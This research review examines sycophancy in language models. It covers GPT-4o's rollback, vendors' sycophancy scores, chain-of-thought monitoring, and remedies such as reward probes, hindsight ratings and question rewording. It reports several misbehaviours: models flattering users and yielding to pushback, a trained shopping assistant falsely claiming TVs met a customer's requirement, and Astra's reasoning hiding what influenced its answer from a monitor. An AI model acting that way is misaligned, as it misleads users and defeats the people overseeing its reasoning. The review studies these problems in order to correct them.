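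Still, OpenAI hedged the explanation and published it only a week after the release. The rollback can't confirm it, because restoring the old version reversed all the changes at once. To test the explanation, OpenAI could train one copy of the model with every change except the thumbs signal and another with only the thumbs signal, then measure sycophancy in both and in the full update. OpenAI often tests adjustments independently before combining them, so it may already have had some of these models. It published neither this comparison nor sycophancy scores for the model before and after the update.

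The case also can't show whether it matters that the people who asked the questions rated the answers themselves. Shapira and colleagues suspect that such ratings favour agreement more than independent ones do, but OpenAI did not report what independent raters thought of the same answers.

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reported that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy and was central to several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions among users. If that score belongs to a version other than the April update, the changes that OpenAI withdrew cannot have been the only source of GPT-4o's sycophancy.

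### OpenAI's later measurements

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It later reported substantial improvements in GPT-5, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), a fact-checking note on developers' claims. Some of its later safety tests cover related harms. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which supplements its report on how it tested the model, compares the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model on two new sets of prompts, one about unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and one about mental health. Another model judges whether each answer breaks OpenAI's policies. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI made both topics part of its standard pre-release review and specified that the mental-health tests cover users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

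OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, covers safety, health, factual errors and alignment but has no section on sycophancy. It does report tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad answers during long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, and Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a test could catch a model that encourages a delusion, but it would miss the one-sided caffeine answer, which breaks no policy.

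One experiment in the card comes closer to sycophancy, although OpenAI ran it to test whether a monitoring model could tell what had influenced Astra by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Researchers made a controlled change to a task, such as adding a hint, and checked whether the monitor noticed the effect. One set of health questions was called "Patient Opinion", which suggests that the change was to add a patient's opinion. The change shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning made the conclusion look independent.

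OpenAI doesn't give the size or direction of this shift. But it withholds results when fewer than 10% of cases show a detectable effect. It reported results for these questions at most reasoning settings, so the change must have affected at least 10% of cases at those settings. Some of the shifts may have been justified, because a patient's opinion can contain useful information. Checking this would require comparing the answers with the medical evidence, as the paired-question studies tried to do.

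The card also gives results on HealthBench, a public test that scores answers to health questions against lists of criteria. Astra scored 58.3 out of 100, compared with 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are averages over the whole test, so they don't show whether answers about side effects have become more balanced. The scoring corrects for length because longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria. Answers lose 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and shorter ones gain at the same rate. The last sentence of the balanced caffeine answer, which says that deaths are rare, would therefore lower the score by 0.4 points for its length. Including it would raise the score overall only if a criterion awarded points for it.

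OpenAI counts it as an improvement that Astra adds fewer "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats", but the card doesn't report whether Astra has also dropped useful caveats, such as how rarely a side effect occurs.

### Anthropic's scores, and one for Google

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists sycophancy among the subjects of a broad alignment assessment. According to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018*, the company reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1.

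The scores come from Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for auditing how models behave. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) describes Petri 2.0's scale, which runs from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Each score combines how often a behaviour occurs with how severe it is, so it isn't a percentage of answers. If the earlier figures used the same scale, a 75% reduction could be a fall from 4 to 1, which doesn't mean three-quarters fewer sycophantic answers.

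Despite its headline, that article reports that Opus 4.7 scored about the same on sycophancy as earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models. Expert testers also found the model prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", the behaviour that Blank and colleagues studied. A model can evidently score well overall and still give in when users object.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored noticeably worse than Opus 4.7 in the same comparison. Anthropic designed the test and ran it on its competitors' models, so an independent repeat would be more convincing. Anthropic's test is also a poor substitute for Google's own measurements, which might define sycophancy differently.

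Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts than its predecessor and about as good on mental health. These results predate the newest flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which were all released within ten days of one another, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

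### Whether any measure would catch a one-sided answer

The descriptions of these measures don't suggest that any of them compare answers about something's dangers with answers about its benefits. The table describes how each measure might treat the one-sided caffeine answer.

| Measure | What counts against the model | Effect of the one-sided caffeine answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sycophancy score | Frequent or severe sycophancy | Perhaps a worse score if the user had expressed a fear of caffeine, but probably none for the plain question |
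| OpenAI's tests of mental health and emotional reliance | Messages that break its policies | None |
| OpenAI's test of factual accuracy | Factual errors, in conversations where users had flagged one | None, because every statement is true |
| HealthBench | Failing to meet the criteria for a prompt | A lower score only if a criterion asks for the size or likelihood of the risk |
| Anthropic's test of political even-handedness | Treating political sides unequally | None, because the subject isn't political |

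The test of factual accuracy also uses only conversations in which a user noticed a mistake, and omissions are harder to notice.

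## Remedies and what they reveal about the cause

If ratings make a model's answers one-sided, changing only the ratings should make them less so. Blank and colleagues ran this kind of test on models' tendency to yield to objections by swapping the labels in their preference data. Most remedies are weaker evidence about a habit's cause because they can suppress it wherever it came from. A penalty added to the reward can suppress a habit learned from pretraining text, and a new instruction in the prompt can suppress one learned from ratings. Researchers have aimed these remedies at flattery, stereotypes and misleading sales advice, so their effect on answers about caffeine's dangers has to be inferred.

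### Penalising agreement in the reward model

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, looked for signs of sycophancy in a reward model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading an answer. They trained a probe, a very simple classifier, on about 400 examples of sycophantic and other answers, then subtracted its output from the reward:

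new score = old score − λ × sycophancy score

Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest sufficient penalty from theory. Papadatos and Freedman chose λ by a rule of thumb, so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the original score across answers to the same prompt.

The researchers tested the penalty on comments about poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. An open model, OpenChat-3.5, wrote the comments, using best-of-N sampling with N up to 32. With UltraRM, a reward model fitted to both human and synthetic comparisons, the comments followed the user's opinion more closely as N grew, but with the penalty they followed it less closely. With Starling-RM, which learned only from synthetic comparisons, the comments became less sycophantic even without the penalty, and the penalty sped up the decline.

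The penalty therefore worked whether or not the original reward encouraged flattery, so its success is weak evidence about the cause. The difference between the two reward models is more informative, because only the one fitted partly to human ratings made flattery worse. But the other, Starling-RM, is also smaller (7 billion parameters against 13 billion), and Papadatos and Freedman suggest that it may not have been capable enough to learn to favour sycophancy. They add that the model used to produce its synthetic data also tended to flatter.

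The method is cheap, with the GPT-4 judgements for the main experiment costing about $300, but it requires access to the reward model's internals, which the makers of leading closed models don't give to outsiders.

Another difficulty is that strengthening some internal features might make a model less agreeable without making its account of caffeine more complete. For example, the later paper *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) includes a feature labelled as finding a flaw in the user's premise to justify not complying. One of that feature's sample texts calls a yes-or-no question "bland, even insipid".

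### Ratings given after the outcome

Changing when people give their ratings provides a cleaner test. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how well it will turn out, and that the advice can distort this prediction. Their remedy, hindsight feedback, is to simulate what the user does next and what happens, and to show raters the result before they judge the advice.

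The researchers trained shopping assistants on 10,000 comparisons in which a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the rater. Training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied but reduced the real benefit to them. For example, one assistant falsely claimed that two televisions met a customer's requirement for 8K resolution.

Two hundred people then tried assistants trained in each way. The benefit score is −1 for buying something that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

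| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two kinds of training differed mainly in what the rater knew, so the result is good evidence that uninformed ratings can cause a model to mislead. But the raters in training were simulated, and the assistants' slant was positive, exaggerating good features and playing down bad ones.

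Hindsight might do less to correct excessive alarm. In the human study, buyers learned whether the product met their needs, but those who didn't buy got no further information, so anyone an assistant had wrongly discouraged would never have found out. An assistant that talked every customer out of buying would have scored 0 for benefit, a higher score than the assistant trained on immediate ratings got.

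The same asymmetry would affect advice about caffeine. A woman who gives up coffee after reading an alarming list, and then stays healthy, may credit the list. To judge it fairly, she would need to know what would probably have happened if she had kept drinking coffee. Liang and colleagues also tried training with a simulated rater that had all the relevant information. A single simulated outcome will usually not include a rare harm, so the rater's information would have to include the harm's frequency, which the one-sided answer leaves out.

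### Examples in which the user's opinion is irrelevant

Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy without using ratings. They took simple claims known to be true or false, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, and added an invented professor who agreed or disagreed with each one. The correct reply depended only on the claim. They then fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models further, using five of these examples for every ordinary one. This took 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

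Afterwards, the models repeated users' opinions on questions without a correct answer 4.7–10.0% less often. The larger models also stopped agreeing with users who endorsed absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. The smallest model instead began to endorse the false sums every time, even when the user gave no opinion. Papadatos and Freedman point out that the improvement on opinion questions came mostly from the test about language research and did not carry over to the tests about politics and philosophy.

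Instruction tuning had made these models more sycophantic, and training on more examples partly reversed the effect, so neither the problem nor the remedy required human ratings. Wei and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have failed to teach the models to distinguish a user's opinions from the user's instructions. A similar confusion could arise with risk questions if a model treats the word "dangers" as an instruction to leave out everything else.

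An equivalent dataset for risk would give anxious and relaxed users the same facts about the same substance. It would need the filter that Wei and colleagues used to remove claims that a model got wrong when the prompt included no opinion. Without the filter, their 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically. If a model can't reliably state how often caffeine disturbs the heart's rhythm but has to include a frequency in every answer, it may learn to make one up.

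### Written principles instead of preferences

Developers can also give raters a list of faults to look for instead of asking which answer is better. Cheng argues that faults are easier to define than preferences because a rater can check each one separately, whereas "better" mixes accuracy, tone, length and other qualities. His main example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI.

This method is fairly well suited to catching omitted context, because a judge can check whether an answer gives the likelihood of a harm without deciding how good the answer is overall. But Cheng's claim that such prohibitions never conflict is wrong for risk questions. When an effect is fatal but extremely rare, a rule against needless alarm conflicts with a rule against hiding serious harms.

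The evidence that principles reduce sycophancy is also thin. Cheng cites *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* for the claim that Claude is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on preferences, but that study found sycophancy in Claude 2 as well. Vague principles could even make matters worse, given that the AI judges tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues usually chose the more flattering answer. (The same researchers' retraining on reversed pairs, which reduced the preference for vagueness, is stronger evidence for changing the comparisons directly.)

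### Rewording the question

Other remedies don't change the trained model. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared questions with assertions of the same content. The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements. Some statements were plain, some began "I believe" and others began "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all of them, and two of those models graded the answers for sycophancy.

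Questions produced almost no sycophancy, but assertions produced much more, especially confident ones in the first person. The researchers had a model turn each assertion into a neutral question before answering it. They estimated that this cut the odds of an answer exceeding any given sycophancy score by a factor of 2.6 when one model did both steps, and 5.4 when a separate model did the rewording. Telling the model not to be sycophantic cut the odds by a factor of only 1.9. The two-model version requires an extra model call for every message.

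*Ask Don't Tell*, a plain-language summary from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends the rewording method to developers and advises users to ask whether something is true instead of saying they believe it. This would help someone who writes "I'm convinced coffee is ruining my heart", but not someone who asks "What are the dangers of caffeine?", because the rewording instruction leaves questions unchanged.

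The instruction would change that answer only if it broadened the question, perhaps to "How safe is caffeine, and for whom?" Leung and Urminsky's hidden instruction to give a balanced view did something similar, and readers rated the answers no less useful. But the model then no longer answers quite what the user asked, which could annoy the pharmacology student. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewording could subtly change a user's meaning, particularly on medical matters.

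### Considering the opposite question

A model can also check its answer against the opposite wording. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, gave models ten worked examples of a five-step routine: identify what the user suggests, work out the answer under the opposite suggestion, reason from general knowledge, answer as if the user had suggested nothing, then decide. They measured sycophancy as

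S = log₁₀( share of "yes" answers when the user suggests yes / share of "yes" answers when the user suggests no )

A score of 0 means the suggestion makes no difference, and a score of 1 means "yes" is ten times as common when the user suggests it. On contested yes-or-no questions, Llama 4 Scout's score with moderately confident users fell from 0.97 to 0.07. Most of the other models also ended near zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to contradict users and did so more, scoring −0.37 with the most confident ones. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic did not work reliably and made Llama more sycophantic.

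Bhalla and Gligorić also checked whether the routine had made Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignore its users altogether, and found that its answers still changed when the prompt contained real evidence. The routine makes prompts and answers longer, so the researchers propose using S to train models directly.

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) applied a similar idea to social stereotypes. The model answers, rewrites the question with the opposite framing, drafts a guideline for treating both versions fairly, and revises its answer, which takes four calls per question. On a multiple-choice test, this reduced the difference in bias between positive and negative wordings by an average of 92% across eight small and medium-sized models. On open-ended questions, the gain was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, the one model with detailed results, whose gap in harmful answers fell from 3.1 percentage points to 1.7.

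Negative wording produced more bias on the multiple-choice test, but positive wording produced more harmful answers on the open-ended one, apparently because it made the stereotypes harder for models to recognise. A general difficulty with negative questions would not explain both results. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate bias in the training data from bias introduced during training. Rewording and the five-step routine have the same limit.

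A model should reach the same conclusion whether a user asks "Is caffeine safe?" or "Is caffeine dangerous?", but it need not give the same answer to a question about caffeine's dangers as to one about its benefits.

### Protecting true warnings

A penalty for sycophancy can also punish correct answers. The first version of Papadatos and Freedman's probe, trained only on opinion questions, treated all agreement as sycophantic, even agreement that the earth is round. They then added film-review examples in which agreement counted as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. But their poetry examples still labelled negative comments on a poem the user disliked as sycophantic and neutral ones as acceptable. That is reasonable for poems, but a frightened user who asks about mixing bleach with ammonia should be told emphatically that it is dangerous. The same rule could penalise that answer because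 it agrees with the user's fear.

A penalty on negative content has the same flaw. The scores below are invented, and they cover three answers to the caffeine question: the one-sided list, the balanced answer, and a bare reassurance that a few cups a day are harmless for most people. One penalty subtracts twice the share of sentences about harm, and the other subtracts 0.1 for each of four pieces of context that an answer lacks.

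| Answer | Original score | Share about harm | After penalty on harm | Context missing | After penalty on missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided list | 1.0 | 90% | −0.8 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Balanced | 0.8 | 60% | −0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Bare reassurance | 0.2 | 10% | 0.0 | 3 | −0.1 |

The penalty on harm puts the bare reassurance first, so a pregnant woman would no longer learn that doctors usually advise her to have less caffeine. A lighter penalty could put the balanced answer first, but only at weights between about 0.7 and 1.2, and the right range would be different for bleach. The penalty on missing context puts the balanced answer first at any weight above 0.05 per item, because it doesn't penalise warnings but removes the advantage of omitting everything else.

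Common measures of sycophancy can miss this kind of over-correction. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), which covers 106 models, points out that many of these measures treat zero as the best score, so they can't detect a model that has begun to disagree too much. *AfriSyCo* (2026) describes a benchmark, SycoBench-600, that scores resistance to misleading pressure separately from willingness to accept a genuine correction. A test for risk questions likewise needs separate scores for topics where the fear is exaggerated and topics where it is justified.

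### What a rubric for risk answers would score

Dubois and colleagues used a rubric that scores answers from 0 to 3 on each of excessive agreement, flattery, avoiding disagreement, matching the user's preferences and seeking validation. The one-sided caffeine answer might well score 0, the best result, on all five, so a rubric for risk answers would have to score context directly.

| Item | Earns full marks | Earns nothing |
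|---|---|---|
| Size of the risk | How often the harm occurs, and at what dose | A list of harms with neither |
| Certainty | Well-established effects kept apart from suspected ones | Every effect presented as equally settled |
| Who is affected | The groups at higher risk, and whether most people belong to them | "Risks vary from person to person" |
| Main contrary evidence | The best evidence that the risk is small, or a plain statement that there is none | No such evidence, or a paragraph on unrelated benefits |

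Even the balanced caffeine answer from the start falls short of this standard, because it doesn't distinguish effects that trials have confirmed from those that rest on weaker evidence. It covers who is affected well, and it covers size fairly well by mentioning a few cups a day and rare deaths.

The last item matters most for true warnings. A model rewarded for contrary evidence on every topic would learn to find some against the warning about mixing bleach and ammonia, so an answer that says there is none has to earn full marks. The judge would also need to check accuracy first and give no marks to an answer that invents a frequency or omits a serious harm. Otherwise, training would reward confident numbers whether or not they were true. If the user has asked only for a list, as the student did, one sentence covering the four items should be enough.

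Judges can score the same answers differently even when they use a detailed rubric. Dubois and colleagues had two models grade the same answers on the same five criteria, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave systematically higher sycophancy scores than GPT-5. The difference between the graders was nearly as large as the effect of the best remedy, measured on the same statistical scale. Before using a risk rubric as a reward, a developer would need to compare the judge's scores with those of doctors or other specialists, especially on answers that contain a justified warning.
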